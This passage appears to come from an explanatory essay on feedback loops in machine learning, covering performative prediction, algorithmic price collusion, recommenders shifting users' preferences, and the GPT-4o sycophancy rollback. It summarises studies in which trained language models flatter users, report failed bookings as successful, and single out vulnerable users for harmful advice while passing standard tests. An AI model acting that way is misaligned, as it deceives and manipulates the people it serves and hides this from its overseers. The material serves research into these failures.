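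*Exogenous feedback* occurs when the wider domain changes in response to the policy. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that smart thermostats could change what people consider a comfortable home and alter regional electricity demand. Suppose the thermostats in 100,000 electrically heated homes learn that power is cheap at 3 a.m. and all start heating then. Demand jumps at that hour, the supplier raises the price, and heating then becomes expensive. Testing a single thermostat would not have revealed this.

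The RL formalism represents control feedback as the policy's choice of actions and behavioral feedback as the training update. Exogenous feedback falls outside the formalism because it changes the reward and transition functions, which the formalism treats as fixed.

Designers partly decide where this boundary falls. Gilbert and colleagues (2023) note that a policy could in principle predict such changes if it observed enough and planned far enough ahead, but they doubt that this is feasible in practice. A thermostat, for example, would need data on the regional grid and a planning horizon of months. Widening the boundary also creates a risk, because once an effect on people or markets falls within a policy's horizon, training can reward the policy for exploiting it. Gilbert and colleagues point out that contextual bandits avoid this risk because they ignore effects on later situations and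 so are not optimized to manipulate anyone.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Mathematical work on these loops began in supervised learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road after a concert, so everybody takes that road and it becomes the slowest.

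Let D(θ) be the data that arise once people use a model with parameters θ, and let L(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. Two definitions of a good model then come apart:

stable: θ_S minimizes L(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ

optimal: θ_O minimizes L(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A stable model is the best one for the data it produced. An optimal model is the best one when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce. Engineers can check for stability by retraining the model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to check because it depends on how the world would have responded to every other model.

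Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a simplified version, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities are both 75 percent. The optimal value is one third, where the model predicts 83 percent and the true probability is 77 percent. Although the optimal model overestimates the probability of heads, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its higher prediction makes the coin more predictable.

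A model that fully accounts for its influence on the world can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. Gilbert and colleagues warn that this may conflict with other goals. For example, a lender judged only on how accurately it predicts defaults could benefit from making sure that doubtful borrowers default.

### When retraining settles and when it runs away

Companies usually deal with changed data by retraining. A version with a single number shows what can happen. Let x(t) be the default rate that a bank predicts in round t. The bank charges more interest when x(t) is higher, and the default rate that follows is a + b x(t). If the next model learns this new rate exactly, then

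x(t+1) = a + b x(t)

Here a is the default rate without any extra charge for risk, and b measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The predictions stop changing if they reach x* = a/(1 − b), because that value reproduces itself. Subtracting x* from both sides gives

x(t+1) − x* = b (x(t) − x*)

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from x* by b. If b is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the predictions converge to x*. If b is 1.2, the distance grows by 20 percent each round. The table starts from a prediction of zero, with a = 4 percent.

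| Round of retraining | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 2.8% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 2.7% | over 100% |

A negative b could arise if the bank offered advice to borrowers who seemed likely to default. The predictions then swing above and below the final value as they approach it. With b at 1.2, the formula gives an impossible default rate by the tenth round, so it would have to stop applying before then, for example because the bank stops lending.

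The case that settles at 8 percent may be the most worrying, because nothing appears to be wrong. The bank predicts that 8 percent of borrowers will default, and 8 percent do, but half of those defaults happen only because of the interest the bank charged in response to its own predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best parameters. They also give an example in which retraining never settles. The outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so each retrained model predicts the opposite of the one before. Similarly, a navigation app that sent every driver to whichever of two roads had been faster the day before would keep switching between them.

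Convergence under retraining is weak evidence that a model is good. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can be the worst model available. In one version of their example, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better, and the data z respond to the model as z = 0.6θ. The best parameter for fixed data is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, moving it towards 0. But substituting 0.6θ for z gives a loss of −0.1θ², which is highest at exactly 0. Each retraining therefore improves the fit to the latest data but increases the loss once the data respond.

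### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended these ideas to policies. Deploying a policy π creates an environment M(π), with its own reward function and transition function. Let J(π, M) be the average return of policy π in environment M. Then

stable: π_S maximizes J(π, M(π_S)) over all π

optimal: π_O maximizes J(π, M(π)) over all π

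They show with a small example that the two can differ. In terms of the video app, suppose θ is the share of clips that are not about football. A football clip earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, because variety keeps viewers from tiring of football, and any other clip earns 0.5 − 0.2θ. If the app shows only football, both types earn 0.5 per clip in that environment, so no change looks worthwhile and the policy is stable.

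The optimal policy shows other clips a quarter of the time. Football then earns 0.55 and the other clips earn 0.45, for an average of 0.525. But this policy is not stable under retraining. Because football earns more in the policy's data, an algorithm retrained on that data would show only football, and the average would fall back to 0.5.

#### A simulation that never left its starting point

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, tested repeated retraining in a simulated environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equaled the probability that the policy chose it. The starting policy chose all four actions with equal probability, so each earned 0.25. Retraining treated these equal rewards as fixed, so no action scored better than another, and the policy stayed the same for the whole run.

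A policy that always chose the same action in a given state would earn 1 at every step, four times as much as the starting policy. Training also included a bonus for varied choices, but even with this bonus the starting policy would have a total return of about 18.9, compared with 20 for the consistent policy.

A slightly different starting policy would probably not have helped. When the probabilities are close to equal, each retraining roughly halves any small departure from equality, as in the earlier case where b was 0.5, so the algorithm would have returned to the same poor policy.

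Chen and Huang's own method found better policies. It makes small random changes to the policy, measures each variant in the environment that variant creates, and moves the policy in the direction that performed best. With the settings they used, this took about 800,000 evaluations for a policy with only 20 probabilities. An evaluation in a simulator is just a calculation, but with real users each one would mean deploying a different policy and waiting for people to react. The less demanding method can get stuck at a bad policy, and the method that avoids this requires a great deal of experimentation on the surroundings.

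The simulation shows that engineers cannot conclude a policy is good just because retraining has stopped changing it. The simulation is deliberately artificial, and it does not show how often real systems get stuck in this way.

#### Long horizons and slow reactions

Retraining is also not guaranteed to reach a stable policy. Mandal and colleagues proved that it will reach one if the environment reacts smoothly and training includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty their proof requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor, so policies that plan further ahead need a much larger penalty for the guarantee to hold. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which extends the horizon from about 10 steps to about 100, multiplies the required penalty by 10,000. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well settle with a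 much smaller penalty.

People also take time to react to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies surroundings that depend on their own past as well as on the current policy. One remedy is to keep a policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that the surroundings have time to adjust. The paper also introduces a method that combines data from several rounds, which converged significantly faster than earlier approaches in simulations.

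How quickly users adapt to a new policy affects how long a safety test should last. Suppose that after a new release, users close a tenth of the remaining gap between their old and new habits every day. They will have made about half of the change after a week, but only about 2 percent of it after five hours, the interval between Cursor's releases of Composer. A developer that retrained at that pace would collect nearly all its data from people who were still adjusting to earlier versions.

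### Several learners at once

A policy's surroundings may include other policies that are also learning. Whenever one policy changes, the transition function changes for the others, even if the physical world and the human users stay the same.

Pricing is the best-studied example. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing sellers that set their prices with *Q-learning*, an RL method that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. Here the actions were prices, and the state was the prices charged in earlier rounds. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. The researchers attributed this to learned punishment, in which one seller retaliated if the other cut its price, making undercutting unprofitable.

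Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation and found the same high prices and apparent retaliation. They then froze the learned policies and tested whether the retaliation kept prices up. It deterred only price cuts that a profit-maximizing seller would not have chosen anyway. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them. On this account, prices stayed high because the programs explored too little, not because the threat of retaliation was effective.

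These policies were tables that anybody could read, yet researchers still disputed the reason for their behavior six years later. Progress required experiments on the policies, as it did with the Sokoban networks. A neural network that set prices from hundreds of inputs would be harder to investigate.

#### High prices without a strategy

Sellers can also end up with high prices without learning any strategy towards each other. Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells 10 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. If each seller chooses its best price given the other's, both charge 3.33. Now suppose neither seller knows about the other and they happen to raise and lower their prices together. Each then observes sales of 10 − p, since q equals p, and concludes that customers are half as sensitive to its price as they are. The best price under that mistaken estimate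 is 5, the same price a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge.

Either seller could raise its profit from 25 to about 28 by cutting its price to 3.75 while the other stayed at 5. Neither discovers this, because their data contain no example of one price changing alone.

The effect does not depend on perfectly matched price changes, which are unlikely in practice. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that firms can end up charging above competitive prices just by estimating demand with a model that leaves out their rivals and then choosing the best price for that estimate. This procedure is closer to supervised learning than to RL. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) separates two explanations in the literature: algorithms that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, and algorithms that make statistical mistakes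 because their models are faulty. Customers pay too much in both cases, but the remedies differ because a ban on retaliation would not correct a statistical mistake.

#### How far the simulations carry over

Learned collusion can be fragile. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which it gave way to competitive pricing when the algorithms met opponents they had not trained with, or when their exploration favored low prices. Q-learning is also slow, which has been one reason to doubt its relevance to real markets. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much faster in some runs.

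According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), self-learning algorithms are increasingly popular among companies that supply pricing software to smaller sellers on platforms like Amazon. Economists have also studied whether algorithmic pricing affected prices in the German petrol market, where it became widespread. Price data alone cannot show whether the stations' software used RL, or which of the two explanations applies.

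Programs that follow fixed rules can cause trouble through feedback between them, even if none of them learns. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. One large automated program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume. Other programs bought these contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. With RL, programs could also learn to depend on one another's reactions during long periods of calm.

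### The objection from retrained supervised models

Most of the loops described so far do not require RL, and several of the clearest examples, such as predictive policing, use supervised learning. Gilbert and colleagues note that predictive policing systems can amplify racial bias by sending more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but 60 percent of past records come from the first district because police spent more time there. A model predicts where officers will record crime, and the department assigns patrols in proportion to its predictions. If officers record crime in proportion to the number of patrols, the next set of records will again be split 60 to 40. The model predicts these records accurately and is performatively stable, so retraining it on them will not correct the imbalance. If the department instead concentrates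 patrols by assigning them in proportion to the square of each prediction, the first district's share of the records rises from 60 percent to 69, 84 and then 96 percent in three rounds. If patrols deter crime, which Perdomo and colleagues mention as a possibility, the loop would be weaker or might even reverse.

A supervised model can therefore produce a loop that locks in an error or makes it grow. The usual distinction is that RL *optimizes through* the loop, whereas supervised learning ignores it. The policing model's training takes the records as given and never compares the records that different patrol plans would generate, so it doesn't favor plans that make crime easier to predict. An RL policy rewarded for arrests over a year would be trained on such comparisons. If early patrols in one district led to more arrests there later, training would make those patrols more likely, whether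 or not they made anybody safer.

The reply is right about control feedback but much less convincing about exogenous feedback. Chen and Huang's simulation used an RL algorithm for retraining, and it stayed at a poor policy because it treated the environment as fixed in every round. It planned ahead within that environment but did not model how the policy had shaped it. Like the policing model, standard RL does not account for this loop.

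Supervised learning can also account for its own influence on the data. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to a model, then choosing the model with the lowest error after that response. Whether this is an improvement depends on the objective. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that the schools can help them. If the help works, the predictions are wrong even though the program has succeeded. A system that maximized accuracy after accounting for the effect of its predictions would do better if the schools withheld the help.

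A company may take account of the feedback loop even when its training program ignores it. Suppose a company retrains a supervised model every week, compares versions on live users, and keeps whichever earns the most. It is then selecting for effects on users, although no single training run does so. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". The comparison has mathematical support, since Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative prediction is a special case of RL's formal framework, with the deployment of a model as the action. But a company that tests one version a week takes only 52 such actions a year, while an RL policy may take millions, so the company's search is far slower and leaves people more time to notice problems.

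Prediction models and policies differ in stability even when they are retrained in the same way. Earlier work showed that a random mixture of prediction models can always achieve stability on average, however abruptly the data change in response. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proved that this fails for policies. Without assumptions about how the environment responds, a mixture of policies is guaranteed only *local* stability, which means that no small adjustment would improve it. Mandal constructed a chain of states, with reward only at the end, in which a mixture can be locally stable although every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount. This happens because an alternative policy may visit states that the current one rarely reaches, so the current policy's experience is a poor guide to what the alternative would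 earn.

The kind of feedback loop a policy can cause depends on whether its designers included changes in users' habits within its horizon. If they did, training can reward the policy for changing those habits; otherwise, the policy can still cause the same accidental loops as a retrained classifier. If the policy is opaque, engineers may be unable to tell whether a change in users' behavior is a side effect or something the policy has learned to cause.

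## Systems that score better by changing the people they serve

A recommender can raise watch time by finding clips that suit its users better, but watch time also rises if the users become easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes.

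A recommender can change who uses the service or what those people want. Such shifts can also be welcome. For example, a collision warning system that works will make collisions rarer in its own data.

### Causing a shift, gaining from it and learning to do it

A system can shift its users' preferences without raising its score. Suppose a user of the video app likes football and cooking equally and watches clips of either kind for 2 minutes. The app chooses clips using a model that predicts watch time, and its developers retrain the model every night. After one night's retraining, the app happens to show slightly less cooking. The user loses some interest in cooking, so the app shows even less after the next retraining, and after a few months it shows only football. The user still watches each clip for 2 minutes, so narrowing their tastes has not raised the app's score.

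Now suppose that ten football clips in a row would hold this user for only 1.5 minutes each, but would turn them into a fan who watches every later football clip for 3 minutes. The app could then gain watch time by narrowing the user's tastes. A model that maximizes watch time on only the next clip still won't show the first football clip, because 1.5 minutes is less than 2. An RL policy might, depending on γ. With γ at 0.9, the first ten football clips lose about 3.3 minutes of discounted watch time and the later ones gain about 3.5, so creating a fan increases the total. With γ at 0.85, the loss is about 2.7 minutes and the gain is only 1.3.

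A system may also have an incentive and not act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* from a learning method if the method would not learn to act on it even with unlimited data and capacity, and *revealed* if it would. The incentive to create football fans is hidden from the model that considers only the next clip. It is revealed to RL with γ at 0.9, but a particular policy may still not learn to act on it if exploration never produces ten football clips in a row.

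In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) propose a test for whether a policy acts on the incentive. They compare the policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever choose differently, the original policy exploits what they call *user tampering*. In the example, the comparison policy would never show the ten dull clips.

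Engineers can run this comparison only in a simulator, because they cannot stop real people from changing. Viewing records do not show whether the app gained from the change, because they show people watching more and more football either way.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems, which they call unit tests, to find out which learning methods reveal an incentive to cause a shift.

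In the supervised test, a model predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but removes the other quantity's variance at the next step. A model fails the test if it learns to predict above 0.5.

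The RL test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. A program that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ set to 0, the program should consider only the current reward and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the program accepts a lower reward now to create a more rewarding situation later, as the video app does when it shows ten dull clips.

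Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *meta-learning*, an outer process that adjusts how the learners learn. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed both tests, even though the reward and γ were the same.

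Each learner still ignored future rewards, but the outer process compared learners whose current rewards already reflected their earlier moves. A habitual cooperator was earning 0 and a habitual defector −0.5, so the process tended to copy the cooperator. This happened even when replacement followed every step, because a learner that cooperates at one step probably cooperated at the previous step too. When the researchers used an ordinary RL algorithm as the outer process, the learners cooperated only if that algorithm added up rewards over more than one step.

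Q-learning, with no outer process, failed the RL test in 10 of 30 runs. In this test, it estimated the value of each move by averaging past rewards. A program that seldom changes its move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so its estimate for cooperation can be as high as its estimate for defection. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, and the program mostly cooperated. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. But they occurred only when the researchers gave the program an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it just after a cooperative move. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

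The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, another learner gets the benefit, so the outer process no longer favors the first. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests and eliminated them for Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

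### A simulated news service

The same researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict which article a user would click. Whenever it showed a user an article in the top position, that type of user became more interested in the article's topic. Users also became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Any recommender would change users somewhat, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would cause more change.

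Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it. Their users' interests changed faster and further, and their user base also changed faster. The user base usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy, perhaps because weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. The result also depended on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests.

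Context swapping did not help here. The copies of the news service became less alike as their users changed, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next. Swapping slowed learning when there was no outer process, and it had no clear effect on the shift when there was one.

The recommender in this simulation was a supervised model, so supervised training does not rule out the problem. Selecting among models using results that arrive after the users have changed reveals the incentive. Companies do this when they test versions on live users, a practice called "human-driven RL". If a company extends such a test from a day to three months to get better data, it may reveal a previously hidden incentive without changing the training program. RL with a long horizon can reveal the incentive without this outer selection process.

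### Do recommenders make people more predictable or more extreme?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this claim in 2019. As Whittlestone and colleagues summarize it, algorithms that maximize clicks have changed people's preferences to make their clicks easier to predict, and have gradually moved people towards more extreme content. Russell suggested that this contributed substantially to the resurgence of fascism and the weakening of NATO and the European Union.

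The argument requires that recommendations change what people want, that predictable people click more, that people with extreme tastes are more predictable, and that the algorithm can discover all this. Simulations have mostly assumed some version of the first three claims and tested the fourth.

#### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning to train a simulated recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They designed the simulated partisan users to become more likely to click on posts from their own side after seeing posts from the opposing side, an effect based loosely on studies of social media.

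The policy spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring left-wing users' views. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. By the second half these users were more partisan, and the policy showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, and showed them posts that matched their existing tastes.

A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then repeatedly recommending the source with the best record. The harmful strategy was therefore hardly necessary for a good score, yet repeated training runs kept producing it.

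In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared an RL recommender with one that considers only the next choice. They scored each one by how well users' choices matched three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

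| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL produced the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that had no appeal under their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty discouraged choices that would score badly under users' initial or natural preferences, and it reduced RL's engagement by about 30 percent.

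The group also trained a model of users on past records, as a company would have to do before deployment. This model correctly ranked the penalized RL policy above the unpenalized one, but it greatly overestimated how well the harmful policy performed. It estimated a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalized policy trained inside the model, while the true score was 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase the recommender's reward. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so the recommender could get more reward from them. The experiment shows that RL can find and exploit such an opportunity, but not that the opportunity exists with real users.

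#### Real users

The strongest recent evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved an overall measure of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

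Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This helps explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, since their algorithms may already have influenced users by then.

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change people. It does not show that the change in their views caused the extra engagement. It also does not show that X's algorithm promoted posts because they would change people, since a post can rank highly just because people click on it today.

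In a separate study that changed the order of posts on X, people whose feeds contained less political hostility spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder. A recommender that maximizes time or likes could therefore favor hostile posts even if nobody's preferences changed.

Studies of YouTube give less support to Russell's claim. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of the site, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is too short to rule out slow change. A co-author of another study, quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers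 People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), concluded that people would probably watch less radical content than they typically do if they followed the recommendations at random.

There is less evidence on whether people become more predictable. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes conflicting research. Some studies find that recommenders narrow people's choices, while others find that individuals explore more widely even as overall demand concentrates on fewer items.

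There is now measured evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but the strategy of changing users to score higher later has so far appeared clearly only in simulations. Gilbert and colleagues also reported that large social media sites still relied mostly on supervised systems in 2022, which is a difficulty for Russell's historical claim, although those systems could have changed people too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

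Language models can also earn approval in ways that do not serve their users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too *sycophantic*, telling people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

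OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains such updates with RL on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

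A small change in the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer wins 0.80 to 0.75. If user ratings count for 60 percent, the flattering answer wins 0.78 to 0.76.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the favorable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

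The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

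OpenAI used user approval both as a reward in training this update and as a reason to release it. The trial could not independently check the new reward signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the model had learned to change users so that they would give better ratings later, and flattery doesn't require this, since it can earn a thumbs-up immediately.

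In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, because a longer horizon can expose delayed harms, such as the trust a site loses by showing clickbait. But as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase the reward.

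### Training on simulated ratings

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user ratings are the main reward. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

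Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted it to. Users could not see when a booking had failed, and the model learned to report failed bookings as successful.

The group then made only 2 percent of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning these users would reward harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and give them such encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average rating would also be uninformative, since 98 percent of users received good answers.

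The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

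The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. The researchers had it reason in a hidden scratchpad, where it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Most of these failures exploit weaknesses that users already have, so they are closer to reward hacking than to a strategy of changing people. The advice task comes closer to such a strategy. The simulated user was undecided about something like trying a drug, and would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to do it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also found that extending the horizon to as many as ten steps made training unstable and did not significantly increase the harm compared with one or two steps, though they expect better long-horizon methods to change this.

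### When influence is manipulation

Tutors, doctors and good books all change what people want, so influence is not wrong merely because it does this. It is also not wrong merely because the system profits from the change. A language-learning app may earn more from users who come to love French, and few of them would object.

The means of influence matter at least as much. The booking model hid a fact the user needed, and its influence would have failed if the user had known. A French lesson still works when the student knows what the teacher is trying to do. Asking whether the influence would still work if fully disclosed identifies many cases of manipulation, but it gives no clear answer when people's standards change along with their preferences.

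Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob hates conspiracy content and would rate it at −100. Seeing it converts him, and from then on he rates it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, as he gives them at each step, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to do this, but afterward he would want it to continue.

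The numbers alone don't determine whether the original Bob's preferences deserve more authority than the later Bob's. The same numbers could describe a man who dislikes exercise until a coach gets him started, and in that case many people would side with the later man.

A reward based on a person's current preferences has the same limitation. It scores every possible future by what the person wants now, so it can count a change of mind as a loss even if the person has learned something. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when designers record his preferences, a system that maximizes them will try to keep him one. Maximizing a person's current preferences can even cause the person to lose them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his current preferences will push him into that life and keep him there.

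Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found serious problems with all of them. These are five of the eight:

| Whose preferences judge the result? | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old views, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that the person ends up approving of |
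| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person do better than that |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often permits the system to do nothing at all |

Designers therefore have to make a moral judgment about which changes are legitimate, and they cannot settle it by using RL to maximize ratings. Some cases are easier, since a developer can forbid a chatbot to lie about a booking without deciding which version of Bob is right. Enforcing such a rule is harder. Williams and colleagues found that their model stopped lying but began discouraging users from travelling.

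## Can an opaque policy be shown to be safe before it is used?

Developers usually check a policy's safety by running it many times and counting how often it does something it must never do. Suppose a delivery robot makes 3,000 independent test trips without a collision. If the chance of a collision on each trip were p, the chance of completing all the tests without one would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the tests give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 collision in 1,000 trips. They don't rule out an average of about 100 collisions a day in a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day. In general, n independent trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

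The bound covers only the kinds of situation the testers sampled. If the robot always crashes on ice, and 1 percent of real trips but none of the test trips are on ice, the real collision rate is at least ten times the bound. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 3,000 trips were 100 runs on each of 30 routes, and whether the robot crashes depends only on the route. Then the testers have effectively made only 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

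All of this applies to classifiers too, but testers can often collect a fair sample of a classifier's inputs in advance. That is harder for a policy, because its own actions affect what it encounters. The agent that kept collecting shields it no longer needed would have passed any number of 25-step tests. Longer tests would have caught that problem. But nobody can observe how a city will respond to 100,000 robots before they are deployed there, although a company can release them gradually.

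An opponent also undermines the statistics by searching for situations in which the policy fails. If a policy fails in one situation in 100,000, 3,000 random trials have a 97 percent chance of missing the failure. An opponent who learns how to create that situation may be able to cause the failure almost every time.

### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

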